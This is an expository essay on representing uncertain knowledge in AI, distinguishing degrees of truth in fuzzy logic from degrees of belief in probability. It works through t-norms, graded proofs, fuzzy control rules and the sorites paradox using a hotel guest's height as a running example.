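# Two-valued and graded truth in the representation of uncertain knowledge by AI systems

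## What is the difference between "half true" and "probably true"?

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that stores facts and rules as explicit statements, so that a computer can draw conclusions from them. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, call the stored collection a knowledge base; a separate set of procedures draws the conclusions. Many such systems use two-valued logic, also called classical or Boolean logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but not both.

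The information that people want to store can be incomplete, imprecise or inconsistent, as Delgrande and colleagues point out. Researchers have often responded by attaching a number between 0 and 1 to each statement. This number can have at least two different meanings. A degree of truth, such as "half true", measures how far a statement holds when all the facts are known. A degree of belief, such as "probably true", measures how strongly an agent (a person or a program) expects a statement to be true when some of the facts are missing.

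### Statements, worlds and entailment

In two-valued logic a statement has one of two truth values, which logicians usually write as 1 for true and 0 for false. Take a hotel that keeps a very small knowledge base about a guest called John:

- If John is over 1.80 m, John needs a long bed.
- If John needs a long bed, John gets a room on the ground floor.

These rules contain three basic statements: that John is over 1.80 m, that he needs a long bed, and that he gets a ground-floor room. Each can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign true or false to all three. Each such assignment is a possible world. The two rules exclude four of the eight. In one of the remaining worlds all three statements are true, and in another all three are false. In the third, John is not over 1.80 m but needs a long bed for another reason, perhaps a bad back, and gets a ground-floor room. In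 the fourth, he is not over 1.80 m and doesn't need a long bed, but gets a ground-floor room for some unrelated reason.

A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every world consistent with the knowledge base. The two rules alone do not entail that John gets a ground-floor room, because that is true in only three of the four worlds. If we add the fact "John is over 1.80 m", only one world remains. John has a ground-floor room in that world, so the knowledge base now entails that he gets one.

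Two statements are logically equivalent if they have the same truth value in every possible world. When every statement is either true or false, "If John is over 1.80 m, he needs a long bed" is equivalent to "Either John is not over 1.80 m, or he needs a long bed", so a program can swap one for the other without changing any conclusion. When values in between are allowed, these two statements can have different truth values, depending on how the logic defines "or". Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, blame known misunderstandings of fuzzy logic on people who overlooked the difference between equivalence in two-valued logic and equivalence in logics with more values.

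Worlds can also represent ignorance. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, describe what an agent knows as the set of worlds that the agent cannot exclude. The agent knows that a statement is true if it holds in all of these worlds, and knows that it is false if it holds in none. Otherwise, the agent does not know whether it is true. There are therefore three possible states of knowledge about a statement that has only two possible truth values.

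### Two ways for John to get 0.5

Suppose the receptionist has measured John at 1.75 m, and the hotel's rule mentions guests who are "tall" instead of guests over 1.80 m. John is a borderline case, and the designer of the system might reasonably enter 0.5 for "John is tall". The word "tall" is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary and leaves borderline cases even for someone who has every measurement.

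Now suppose the height field is blank. "John is over 1.80 m" is definitely true or definitely false, since John has some height, but the hotel cannot tell which because its information is incomplete. If about half of comparable guests are over 1.80 m, 0.5 is a sensible entry here too.

Measuring each John shows the difference. If the John with the blank file turns out to be 1.83 m, the probability that he is over 1.80 m goes to 1, and if he turns out to be 1.77 m, it goes to 0. Measuring the other John gives 1.75 m again, so the degree of truth of "John is tall" stays at 0.5, and a more precise measurement would not move it to 0 or 1. The manager could decree that "tall" means "over 1.80 m", which would make the statement false, but the manager would have changed what the statement means without learning anything about John.

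The first case needs only one world, in which "John is tall" has the value 0.5. The second needs several worlds. "John is over 1.80 m" has the value 1 in some of them and 0 in the others, and 0.5 is the total weight the agent gives to the worlds where it has the value 1. Dubois and colleagues make the same distinction formally. With graded truth, each world assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to the basic statements, while graded belief can keep the worlds two-valued and put weights on them. A system may need both. For example, if the height field is blank and the rule uses the word "tall", the hotel is unsure which degree of truth applies.

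According to Hájek and colleagues, fuzzy logic is for vague statements, which may be more or less true, while probability is for sharp statements, which are either true or false but which an agent may believe more or less strongly. They add that if "uncertainty" refers only to degrees of belief, fuzzy logic does not deal with uncertainty at all. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, Berenji similarly contrasts "Mary is young", which has no clear boundary, with "Mary is a teenager", which leaves open any age from 13 to 19.

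If John's height field is blank, a hotel can telephone him and ask, and it may be worth paying someone to do so. A hotel that already knows his height has to decide how to treat borderline guests instead. A program that stores only "0.5" in both cases discards the information needed to choose between these actions.

Philosophers disagree about whether vague statements have degrees of truth, and some hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Dubois and colleagues defend graded truth as a convenient choice for storing and processing information. They do not try to settle the philosophical dispute, and they say that graded truth contributes nothing to the foundations of formal philosophy.

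### Five sources of a number between 0 and 1

Besides vagueness and incomplete information, the 0-to-1 scale has been used to represent chance, conflict between sources and approximation. Each of these can produce a 0.5 for John or his fellow guests.

| Source of the number | Example | What could replace 0.5 by 0 or 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | "John is tall"; John measures 1.75 m | Only a new, sharper definition of "tall" |
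| Incomplete information | "John is over 1.80 m"; the height field is blank | Measuring John |
| Chance | "The next guest to arrive will be over 1.80 m"; half of all guests are | Waiting for the guest |
| Conflicting sources | "John is over 1.80 m"; his passport gives 1.83 m, his medical file 1.77 m | Finding out which document is wrong |
| Approximation | "John is exactly 1.80 m"; John measures 1.75 m, and the score drops by 0.1 for each centimetre of error | Nothing; the statement is already false |

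Chance and incomplete information are hard to keep apart because one turns into the other. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, recall Émile Borel's example that it makes sense to be uncertain about a coin that has already landed, as long as nobody has looked. The probability of heads is 0.5 both before the toss, when it reflects chance, and afterwards, when it reflects missing information. Dubois raises a more serious problem in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, which is that a uniform probability cannot distinguish pure randomness from a lack of knowledge. An agent who has watched a coin land ten thousand times and an agent who has never seen the coin may both report 0.5, though only the first has good evidence for the figure.

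If the hotel copies two conflicting documents into a two-valued knowledge base, no possible world satisfies them both. Every statement then holds trivially in all remaining worlds, because there are none, so the knowledge base entails everything, including that John is on the ground floor and that he is not. Entering 0.5 avoids this, but it hides that the hotel has too much information about John's height rather than too little.

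Approximation differs from the other cases because the 0.5 in the table belongs to a sharp statement that is known to be false. The number measures only how near the statement comes to a true one. John's height is 1.75 m both here and in the vague case, so the same measurement can yield the same number for two unrelated reasons. Dubois and colleagues describe a version of this for inference. "John is between 1.79 m and 1.85 m" does not entail "John is at least 1.80 m", but every world that fits the premise lies within a centimetre of some world where the conclusion holds, so the inference may be called "close to being true".

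### De Finetti's warning and its afterlife

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a logic with three truth values around 1920 and later extended it to infinitely many. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, published the theory of fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. A man of 1.75 m, for example, might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.5. Fuzzy logic applies the same idea to statements, which can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. It is truth-functional, which means that the value of a compound statement such as "John is tall and John is heavy" depends only on the values of its parts.

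Dubois and colleagues trace the confusion between truth and belief back to pioneers like Łukasiewicz, who read his middle truth value as "possible". In their view, "possible" describes a person's information, specifically what it allows that person to rule out.

By 1935 some philosophers wanted to turn probability itself into a many-valued logic. The proposal came up at a congress of scientific philosophy in Paris, and *The Sessions on Induction and Probability at the 1935 Paris Congress* (Galavotti, 2018) surveys the debates there. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, wanted to replace true and false with a continuous scale of probability, but only for whole sequences of statements. Each single statement was still true or false, and the probability of a sequence came from counting the true statements in it.

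The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability is one person's degree of belief, was also on the programme. Baratgin (2021) reports in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti opened his paper with a long critique of the usual three-valued logic, and that in the same year he wrote a critical review of Reichenbach's use of probabilities as truth values. De Finetti warned against treating doubt about a yes-or-no question as a third answer. Someone who does not know the answer is in doubt between yes and no, and grading that doubt does not produce further truth values.

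De Finetti did use a third value himself, but for conditional statements whose condition fails. Galavotti quotes his example "supposing that I miss the train, I shall leave by car". If he catches the train, the statement is "null", much as a bookmaker calls off a bet when its condition fails. Null means that the conditional statement has no truth value, while the condition and the outcome are each still either true or false.

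According to Dubois and colleagues, de Finetti saw two-valuedness as a convention, a choice about the range of a variable. He did require that the circumstances that would verify or disprove an "event", the kind of thing that can have a probability, "have been fixed in advance" (quoted from his lectures in Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014, *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*). "John is over 1.80 m" meets this requirement, but "John is tall" does not, at least if John is 1.75 m, because two people who bet on it would still disagree after measuring him.

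Moritz Schlick, the leading figure of the Vienna Circle, reached the same conclusion in Paris, although he rejected the idea that probability expresses anyone's expectations. He denied that probability was "a mean between truth and falsity". If truth were the top of the probability scale, he argued, it would be contradictory to call a statement both true and probable. Borel's coin shows that a statement can be both. When the coin lies heads up under someone's hand, "the coin shows heads" is true, but its probability is still one half for a person who has not looked. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, devoted her whole paper to attacking the idea that probability theory generalises the logic of statements. Galavotti judges that her criticism now looks far-sighted, since the programme soon died out.

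This confusion also arose in AI. The abstract of *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* describes a long-lasting misunderstanding in the field, caused by mixing degrees of belief with what logicians call degrees of truth, that persisted despite early warnings from philosophers of probability. Dubois cites researchers who used Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, with a middle value for "unknown", to handle gaps in databases, and others who used Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which adds a value for contradictory reports, to handle inconsistency. As an example of the reverse mistake, Dubois cites a 1993 critique by Charles Elkan that faulted the usual fuzzy rules as a method for handling uncertainty, although in Dubois's view they are not meant for that.

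Much of this diagnosis comes from a small group of researchers, including Dubois and Prade, who offer their own formalism, possibilistic logic, so their judgments of particular systems are open to challenge. The underlying distinction between "half true" and "probably true" is better supported, since de Finetti and Schlick both drew it decades earlier even though they disagreed about what probability is.

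### What a faithful representation must preserve

If degrees of truth and degrees of belief are different things, one can ask whether plain true-or-false statements could stand in for either of them. That question needs a standard. Hosni and Landes set two demands for reasoning under uncertainty: represent all the available information adequately, and quantify all the remaining uncertainty adequately. A stricter version will serve for comparing notations. Call a translation from one notation into another faithful if it meets these conditions:

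- Every original value can be recovered. Rounding "John is tall" from 0.5 down to false fails at once, and so does any scheme that cannot tell 0.5 from 0.6.
- The same conclusions follow, to the same degree, with none lost and none added.
- New facts have the same effect before and after translation. A measurement must still be able to settle "John is over 1.80 m" and must still leave "John is tall" where it was.
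- Situations that differ in the original stay different. A blank height field and a pair of contradictory documents must not end up as the same entry.

The statement "John is tall to degree 0.5" is itself simply true or false, although it is about a degree. The same goes for "The probability that John is over 1.80 m is 0.5". It is therefore easy to keep statements two-valued by putting the number inside them. It is harder to supply the rules for calculating with those numbers, which the knowledge base must then also contain and which differ for degrees of truth and degrees of belief. One can regard the result as ordinary two-valued logic with nothing lost, or regard the numbers and their rules as a graded logic written in two-valued statements.

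A faithful translation, one that preserves everything on the list, may still produce a knowledge base too large or too slow for the hotel to use. Delgrande and colleagues distinguish the problem of finding a notation precise enough to represent knowledge from that of finding procedures that can reason with it effectively.

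## How does a logic with degrees of truth work?

A hotel that stores 0.5 as the degree of truth of "John is tall" presumably gets the number from his height. It also has to use that number to calculate degrees for statements such as "John is tall and heavy" and "if John is tall, he needs a long bed". Fuzzy logic is mainly a theory of this calculation. Engineers often use the name for almost any technique that handles degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* points out, but here it means only the truth-functional logic already described.

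### From heights to degrees

A membership function gives each object its degree of membership in a fuzzy set. For the set of tall guests, the hotel might choose a function that is 0 up to 1.65 m, rises linearly, and is 1 from 1.85 m. John, at 1.75 m, then gets 0.5 as before, and another guest, Karl, at 1.79 m, gets 0.7. An ordinary set is the special case in which the function takes only the values 0 and 1.

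*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) gives the example of the set of numbers "much greater than 1", to which 5 belongs to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 to degree 1. Zadeh called such a description "precise, albeit subjective" and stressed that the idea of a fuzzy set has nothing to do with statistics.

Under Zadeh's rules for combining degrees of truth, "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A, "A and B" gets the smaller of the two degrees, and "A or B" gets the larger. If Karl is tall to degree 0.7 and heavy to degree 0.6, "Karl is tall and heavy" is 0.6 true, "Karl is tall or heavy" is 0.7 true, and "Karl is not tall" is 0.3 true.

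Set theory provides a justification for using the minimum and maximum. One fuzzy set contains another if every object's degree in the first is at least as high as its degree in the second. The minimum then produces the largest fuzzy set that both sets contain, and the maximum produces the smallest one that contains them both, just as intersection and union do for ordinary sets.

### Three versions of "and"

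The minimum ignores everything except the lower degree. A guest who is heavy to degree 0.6 and unmistakably tall gets the same score for "tall and heavy" as Karl, who is only fairly tall. Zadeh's paper already mentioned multiplication as an alternative, and logicians later wrote down what any reasonable "and" should satisfy. A function that meets these conditions is a t-norm, short for triangular norm:

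- The order of the two statements makes no difference.
- With three or more statements, the grouping makes no difference.
- Raising the degree of one statement never lowers the result.
- Combining a statement with a fully true one leaves its degree unchanged.

A t-norm therefore never gives more than the minimum of the two degrees it combines, because combining a degree with full truth leaves it unchanged, and combining it with a lesser degree of truth cannot raise it.

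Three t-norms matter most. The minimum gives Karl 0.6 for "tall and heavy". The product multiplies 0.7 by 0.6 and gives 0.42. The Łukasiewicz t-norm adds up how far each degree falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1. Karl's total is 0.3 plus 0.4, so the result is 0.3. If the total exceeds 1, the result is 0. According to the Stanford entry, every other continuous t-norm can be built from copies of these three.

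The names are a little misleading, since Łukasiewicz never explicitly used the t-norm now named after him (Hájek 2005, *What is mathematical fuzzy logic*). Joseph Goguen worked with the product in the late 1960s, and t-norms became the usual reading of "and" only in the 1980s.

### The largest safe "if"

Modus ponens is the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". In two-valued logic it never leads from truths to a falsehood. In graded logic, B should be at least as true as the combination of A with "if A then B". This requirement limits how true "if A then B" may be. A value of 0 always meets it, but nobody could infer anything from that value, so logicians take the largest value that meets it.

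Suppose A is 0.8 true and B is 0.4 true, and call the unknown degree of the conditional z.

- With the minimum, the smaller of 0.8 and z must not exceed 0.4, so z is 0.4.
- With the product, 0.8 × z must not exceed 0.4, so z is 0.5.
- With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, 0.8 + z − 1 must not exceed 0.4, so z is 0.6.

If B is at least as true as A, even z = 1 is safe, and the conditional is fully true under all three. Writing a and b for the degrees of A and B, the general formulas are:

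| T-norm | "A and B" | Matching "A or B" | "If A then B", when a is greater than b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | b |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | b ÷ a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a + b |

Logicians call the function in the last column the residuum of the t-norm. Each "or" comes from its "and" by negation, so "A or B" has the same degree as "not (not A and not B)", where "not" changes a degree x to 1 − x.

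One could instead copy two-valued logic and define "if A then B" as "not A or B". An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* calls this type of definition straightforward but "logically less interesting". If "or" is the maximum and "John is tall" is 0.5 true, this definition makes "if John is tall, John is tall" 0.5 true, while every residuum makes it fully true. In the Łukasiewicz row the two definitions agree, because "not A or B" has the value min(1, (1 − a) + b), which is also the residuum.

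### Which classical laws fail

Departures from the familiar laws are largest for a statement that is 0.5 true. The table uses 1 − x for "not" throughout and the matching "or" for each t-norm.

| For A = 0.5 | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Classical law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Same value as A |
| A and not A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Always 0 |
| A or not A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Always 1 |

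The minimum satisfies idempotence, the law that repeating a statement adds nothing, but it violates the laws of non-contradiction (second row) and excluded middle (third row). The product violates all three. Łukasiewicz's formulas satisfy non-contradiction and excluded middle at every degree, because the degrees of A and "not A" always add up to 1, but they violate idempotence.

They also break the distributive law. Let A, B and C all be 0.5 true. Then "B or C" is fully true, so "A and (B or C)" is 0.5 true, but "(A and B) or (A and C)" is 0. The product breaks the law too, giving 0.375 for the first formula and about 0.44 for the second. Zadeh's minimum and maximum satisfy it.

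No truth-functional definition of "and" can satisfy both idempotence and non-contradiction in a logic that allows half-true statements and uses 1 − x for "not". When A is 0.5 true, so is "not A", so "A and A" and "A and not A" must have the same value. Idempotence requires that value to be 0.5, while non-contradiction requires it to be 0. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, derived a related collapse to two truth values from a single further classical equivalence.

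Which classical laws fail also depends on the choice of "not" and "or". If "not A" means "if A then something completely false", Łukasiewicz's residuum still gives 1 − x, but those of the minimum and the product give 0 as soon as A is even slightly true. With that stricter "not", "A and not A" is always 0 under the minimum and the product too. The Stanford entry states that excluded middle fails under every t-norm because its "or" is always the maximum. Łukasiewicz logic has two versions of "or", the maximum and its own, and two of "and", the minimum and its own. Hájek and colleagues define all four from "not" and "if". If John is tall to degree 0.5, a designer who writes "John is tall or not tall" in this logic has to choose between an "or" that makes the sentence 0.5 true and one that makes it fully true.

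### Proofs from partly true premises

Suppose "Karl is tall" is at least 0.7 true and "if Karl is tall, he needs a long bed" is at least 0.9 true. In Łukasiewicz logic, the second premise means that the degree of "he needs a long bed" can be at most 0.1 below that of "Karl is tall", so it is at least 0.6. The formula for "and" gives the same figure, 0.7 + 0.9 − 1. This is a lower bound, because other facts about Karl, such as a bad back, might raise the degree. If "and" were the product of the two degrees instead, the bound would be 0.63, and if it were their minimum, the bound would be 0.7.

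The differences grow with the length of the argument. Starting from a fully true statement, a chain of 100 conditionals, each 0.99 true, guarantees a conclusion that is at least 0.99 true under the minimum, about 0.37 under the product, and 0 under Łukasiewicz's formulas. Fuzzy logicians usually rely on this loss of truth to block the sorites paradox, the argument that removing single grains never destroys a heap. In a working system, the loss can be a nuisance. Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues (1989), in *Uncertainty and Incompleteness*, describe an expert-system shell from General Electric that offers a choice of t-norms. They warn that rules arranged in a circle drive every value in the circle to 0 under any t-norm except the minimum, the only idempotent one. Their numbers represent certainty rather than degrees of truth, but the arithmetic is the same.

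Ordinary Łukasiewicz logic cannot express an argument like Karl's, because its proofs yield only statements that are fully true whatever the degrees of their parts. In 1979 Jan Pavelka added a name for every degree of truth to the language, and Hájek later showed that names for the fractions are enough. The resulting system, Rational Pavelka Logic, uses pairs such as ("Karl is tall", 0.7), which makes the two-valued claim that the statement is at least 0.7 true.

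A proof in this system is a list of pairs. Each pair is a premise with its degree, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule to earlier pairs. The main rule is graded modus ponens, which derives B from (A, r) and (if A then B, s) and gives it the Łukasiewicz "and" of r and s as its degree. Some axioms only state the results of calculations with degrees, such as that "if 0.4 then 0.3" has the value 0.9.

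In two-valued logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove everything that the premises entail. Hájek and colleagues instead define completeness to mean that every statement's provability degree equals its truth degree. The provability degree is the highest degree that proofs from the premises can reach or approach. The truth degree is the lowest degree that the statement can have or approach in assignments that respect the premises. In Karl's case, there is a proof that he needs a long bed to degree 0.6. Assigning 0.7 to "Karl is tall" and 0.6 to "Karl needs a long bed" makes the conditional exactly 0.9 true, so no sound proof could establish a higher degree for the bed.

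This theorem depends on Łukasiewicz's formulas. Hájek reports that it fails for every other continuous t-norm, as Pavelka had already shown, because only the Łukasiewicz residuum is continuous. An example with infinitely many premises shows why continuity matters. Suppose the premises are that A is at most 0.1 true, at most 0.01 true, at most 0.001 true, and so on. Together they force A to be 0, so "not A" must be fully true, but a proof can use only finitely many of them. In Łukasiewicz logic the first premise proves "not A" to degree 0.9, the second to 0.99 and the third to 0.999, so the provable degree approaches 1. With the minimum or the product, and "not" defined through the residuum, "not A" is 0 unless A is exactly 0. Finitely many of these premises can't force A to be exactly 0, so no proof establishes "not A" to a degree above 0.

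Even in Łukasiewicz logic, once the language includes "every" and "some", certain statements are fully true under all assignments, yet the system can prove them to every degree below 1 but not to 1 itself. Without those words, checking whether a formula is always fully true falls into the same worst-case difficulty class as the corresponding problem in two-valued logic. Searching for proofs takes more work, though. Bonissone and colleagues point out that a two-valued prover can stop at the first proof it finds, whereas a graded one has to examine all of them in case another yields a higher value.

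### Rules of the form "the more, the more"

Conditionals with degrees of truth can express that one quantity should keep pace with another, which is awkward to express in two-valued logic. Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, call "the redder the tomato, the riper it is" a gradual rule. They derive its meaning by requiring that the tomato's redness, combined with the degree to which the rule permits a given ripeness, not exceed that ripeness. The largest degree that meets this requirement is the residuum. In its simplest all-or-nothing form, the rule permits every case in which the tomato is at least as ripe as it is red and forbids the rest.

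An "if" rule with fuzzy words can express degrees of certainty instead of degrees of truth. Ughetto and colleagues contrast the tomato rule with "the younger a man, the more certainly he is single". Under the tomato rule, a tomato that is red to degree 0.6 must be ripe to at least degree 0.6. A man is either single or not, so if he is young to degree 0.6, the second rule makes it certain to degree 0.6 that he is single and leaves it possible to degree 0.4 that he isn't. A designer who picks the wrong formula confuses a degree of truth with a degree of belief.

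A third type of rule records examples, as in "the bigger a city, the more possible it is that its shops are open in the evening". Its formula is the minimum of the two degrees, which is a form of "and" rather than a conditional. Adding such a rule to a knowledge base can show that more cases are possible but can't rule any out, which is all that adding a conditional rule can do. Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian introduced rules of this type for control in 1975.

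Two gradual rules together can determine an exact answer. Suppose the hotel gives a guest of 1.65 m a bed of 2.00 m and a guest of 1.85 m a bed of 2.20 m, and adds the rule "the closer the guest's height is to one of these heights, the closer the bed is to the matching length". If closeness decreases evenly from 1 at one reference point to 0 at the next, John, at 1.75 m, is close to each reference height to degree 0.5. His bed must then be at least 2.10 m to be close enough to 2.20 m, and at most 2.10 m to be close enough to 2.00 m, so it is exactly 2.10 m. Galichet, Dubois and Prade (2003), in *Fuzzy interpolation and level 2 gradual rules*, describe how such rules reproduce straight-line interpolation between any number of reference points by logical means alone. If the designer relaxes what counts as close for the outputs, the rules permit a band of answers between the points instead of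 a line.

Engineers more often use a method that Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, tried out on a water-cleaning process and a steel-making converter. The condition of each rule is fuzzy, but its conclusion is an ordinary formula. A controller for an electric heater might have these two rules, with T for the room temperature in °C:

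- If the room is cold, power = 3,000 − 100 × T watts.
- If the room is warm, power = 1,000 − 40 × T watts.

Let "cold" fall evenly from 1 at 15 °C to 0 at 25 °C, and let "warm" be 1 minus "cold". At 18 °C the room is cold to degree 0.7 and warm to degree 0.3. The first formula gives 1,200 watts and the second gives 280. The controller multiplies each result by the degree of its condition, adds them up and divides by the sum of the degrees:

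(0.7 × 1,200 + 0.3 × 280) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 924 watts

At 15 °C the same calculation gives 1,500 watts, at 20 °C it gives 600, and at 25 °C it gives 0. A two-valued version that switched from "cold" to "warm" at 20 °C would drop from 1,000 watts to 200 at that point. TU Delft's textbook *SC4081 Knowledge Based Control Systems* treats a graded model like this one as a smoothed version of a curve made from straight pieces.

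This is interpolation, with the degrees of truth as mixing weights. It is hardly inference, because the output of 924 watts at 18 °C satisfies neither formula and no step resembles modus ponens. According to the textbook, fuzzy models can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes, so a good fit to a machine's behaviour is no evidence that "the room is cold" has a degree of truth of 0.7.

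### Where membership numbers come from

The hotel's function for "tall" had no particular source, which is common. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay observe in *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions* that almost every work on fuzzy sets assumes that suitable membership functions exist without examining whether they do.

Some researchers have tried to get degrees of truth by asking people. The book chapter *Elicitation Methods* lists six experimental techniques, beginning with polling. If half of a group agree that a man of 1.75 m is tall, the statement that he is tall gets a degree of 0.5. *Membership Functions I* reports a comparison of four techniques on 22 professors and graduate students: giving single points, giving intervals, spelling out membership functions and comparing cases in pairs. Because the sample was small and entirely academic, the comparison can show how the techniques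 behave but can't establish what "tall" means to other people.

The right technique also depends on what the number is for. *Measurement of Membership Functions* makes this its main point, and Dubois and Prade (1996), in *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning*, distinguish three uses: similarity, preference and uncertainty. For similarity, a 0.5 might record how closely John resembles a typical tall man. For preference, it might record how content he would be with a bed of 2.10 m, and for uncertainty, how possible a height of 1.75 m is for someone the hotel knows only to be "tall". Uncertainty here concerns missing information, so the formulas for degrees of truth need not apply to it.

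The question rarely comes up in industrial controllers. Elkan found that engineers or learning algorithms adjust the numbers until the machine runs well. This is a sound way to build a controller, but the resulting numbers are tuned to the performance of the whole machine and may no longer match how anyone uses the word "cold".

### Is the choice of t-norm arbitrary?

Karl is tall and heavy to degree 0.6, 0.42 or 0.3, depending on the formula used for "and", and we can't find out which is right by measuring Karl further. Hájek asks what justifies calculating "and" by a t-norm at all, and concedes that there is "no definitive answer".

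Ughetto and colleagues reply that the choice should depend on how much the numbers mean. The minimum and maximum need only a ranking. If the hotel is confident that Karl is a clearer case of "tall" than of "heavy" but doesn't trust the exact figures, it can replace every degree by its square without changing which of two combinations ranks higher. Łukasiewicz's "and" doesn't always preserve this ranking. The degrees 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, but their squares, 0.49 and 0.36, give 0. Anyone who uses that formula assumes that the distances between degrees are meaningful, and should be able to justify the assumption. The product, in their view, requires meaningful ratios between degrees.

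Other defenders have tried to derive the formulas from something more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2016) describes a voting model by J. Lawry, in which a statement's degree of truth is the share of voters who accept it. Suppose seven of ten receptionists accept that Karl is tall and six accept that he is heavy. Anywhere from three to six of them could accept both, so the two shares alone don't determine the degree of truth of "Karl is tall and heavy". But if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism that governs every judgment, the six who accept "heavy" are also among the seven who accept "tall", and the minimum is correct. The model also yields the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not". However, "Karl is not tall" then gets 0.3, and so does "Karl is tall and not tall", so three of the ten have to accept a contradiction.

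Robin Giles proposed a betting game in 1974 that justifies Łukasiewicz logic. Each basic statement is tied to an experiment that fails with a fixed probability, and a player who asserts the statement pays the other player one dollar if the experiment fails. Suppose the experiment for "Karl is tall" fails with probability 0.3 and the one for "Karl is heavy" with probability 0.4. A player who asserts "if Karl is tall, he is heavy" must assert "heavy" whenever the opponent asserts "tall". The opponent then expects to pay 30 cents and the player 40, so the player expects a net loss of 10 cents. Subtracting this loss, in dollars, from 1 gives 0.9, which is also the value Łukasiewicz's rule gives when "tall" is true to degree 0.7 and "heavy" to degree 0.6 (1 − 0.7 + 0.6). If "heavy" were less likely to fail than "tall", the opponent would do better not to assert "tall", the loss would be zero,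 and the conditional would be fully true.

The game explains all of Łukasiewicz's formulas at once, which most justifications don't. But it starts from the chance that an experiment fails, and it isn't obvious what the experiment for "Karl is tall" would be. Measuring him wouldn't work, because the result is 1.79 m every time. Asking a randomly chosen guest whether he is tall might work, but the 0.7 would then describe how other people use the word.

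## Do vague words need degrees of truth?

Fuzzy logic gives a designer rules for calculating with degrees of truth, but those rules don't show that "John is tall" has a degree of truth. The best-known argument that it does starts from an ancient puzzle. Philosophers have proposed several other solutions to the puzzle, and the hotel would store something different about John under each one.

### The sorites paradox

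Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. One version runs:

- 1,000 grains of sand make a heap.
- If 1,000 grains make a heap, 999 grains make a heap.
- If 999 grains make a heap, 998 grains make a heap.
- And so on, down to: if 1 grain makes a heap, 0 grains make a heap.
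- Therefore, 0 grains make a heap.

The first premise looks true and the conclusion is absurd. The argument gets from one to the other through a thousand conditionals, using only modus ponens, and each conditional looks true because one grain seems too little to matter. With millimetres in place of grains, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that a guest of 1.00 m is tall.

A shorter version replaces the thousand conditionals with the general premise that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. In two-valued logic, anyone who rejects this premise has to accept that some exact number of grains makes a heap while one fewer does not, which also seems absurd.

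Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, avoided the choice by refusing to apply logic to vague words. W. V. Quine later judged that a simple logic was worth giving up such words for. A hotel that replaces "tall" with "over 1.80 m" follows this advice. The other responses are attempts to keep the vague word.

### A thousand small losses of truth

Suppose that 1,000 grains make a heap to degree 1 and that each grain removed lowers the degree by 0.001, so 500 grains make a heap to degree 0.5 and 0 grains to degree 0. In Łukasiewicz logic, each of the thousand conditionals is then 0.999 true, because its second part is 0.001 less true than its first. One use of modus ponens guarantees a conclusion at least 0.999 true, but 500 uses guarantee only 0.5, and 1,000 guarantee 0. On this diagnosis, people accept the premises because each is almost completely true, and they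 overlook how the small losses add up.

The general premise is also 0.999 true, because it is as true as its least true instance. The claim that some exact number of grains marks the boundary is only 0.001 true under Łukasiewicz's own "and", but 0.5 true if "and" takes the minimum of the two values. The higher value is harder to reconcile with how absurd the claim sounds.

Whether the guarantee can fall to 0 depends on the t-norm. The minimum or product of finitely many degrees above 0 is also above 0, so under either t-norm a finite set of premises can guarantee as little as 0 only if one of them is completely false. In this example, the false one is "if 1 grain makes a heap, 0 grains make a heap". But a completely false conditional is the kind of sharp break that a degree theorist wants to avoid. Joseph Goguen, who in 1969 was among the first to treat vague words with infinitely many truth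 values, used the product. Without such a break, the guarantee in his version shrinks at every step but never reaches 0.

Degree theorists who accept the same arithmetic can still disagree about whether the sorites is valid. If validity only requires that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion, the sorites is valid, but its premises aren't all completely true. The philosopher Kenton Machina requires a valid argument's conclusion to be at least as true as its least true premise. The sorites is then invalid, because its least true premise has a degree of truth of 0.999 and its conclusion has a degree of 0.

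*Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* (Machina, 1976) also gives reasons for believing in degrees of truth that don't depend on the paradox. Suppose Horatio soaks a flower bed and throws young petunias on top of the soil, where some of them survive. It is neither simply true nor simply false that he planted petunias. Machina distinguishes this case from uncertainty and from near misses such as "all crows are black", which is plainly false if a few crows are white. Horatio succeeded to some extent in planting petunias, rather than merely coming close.

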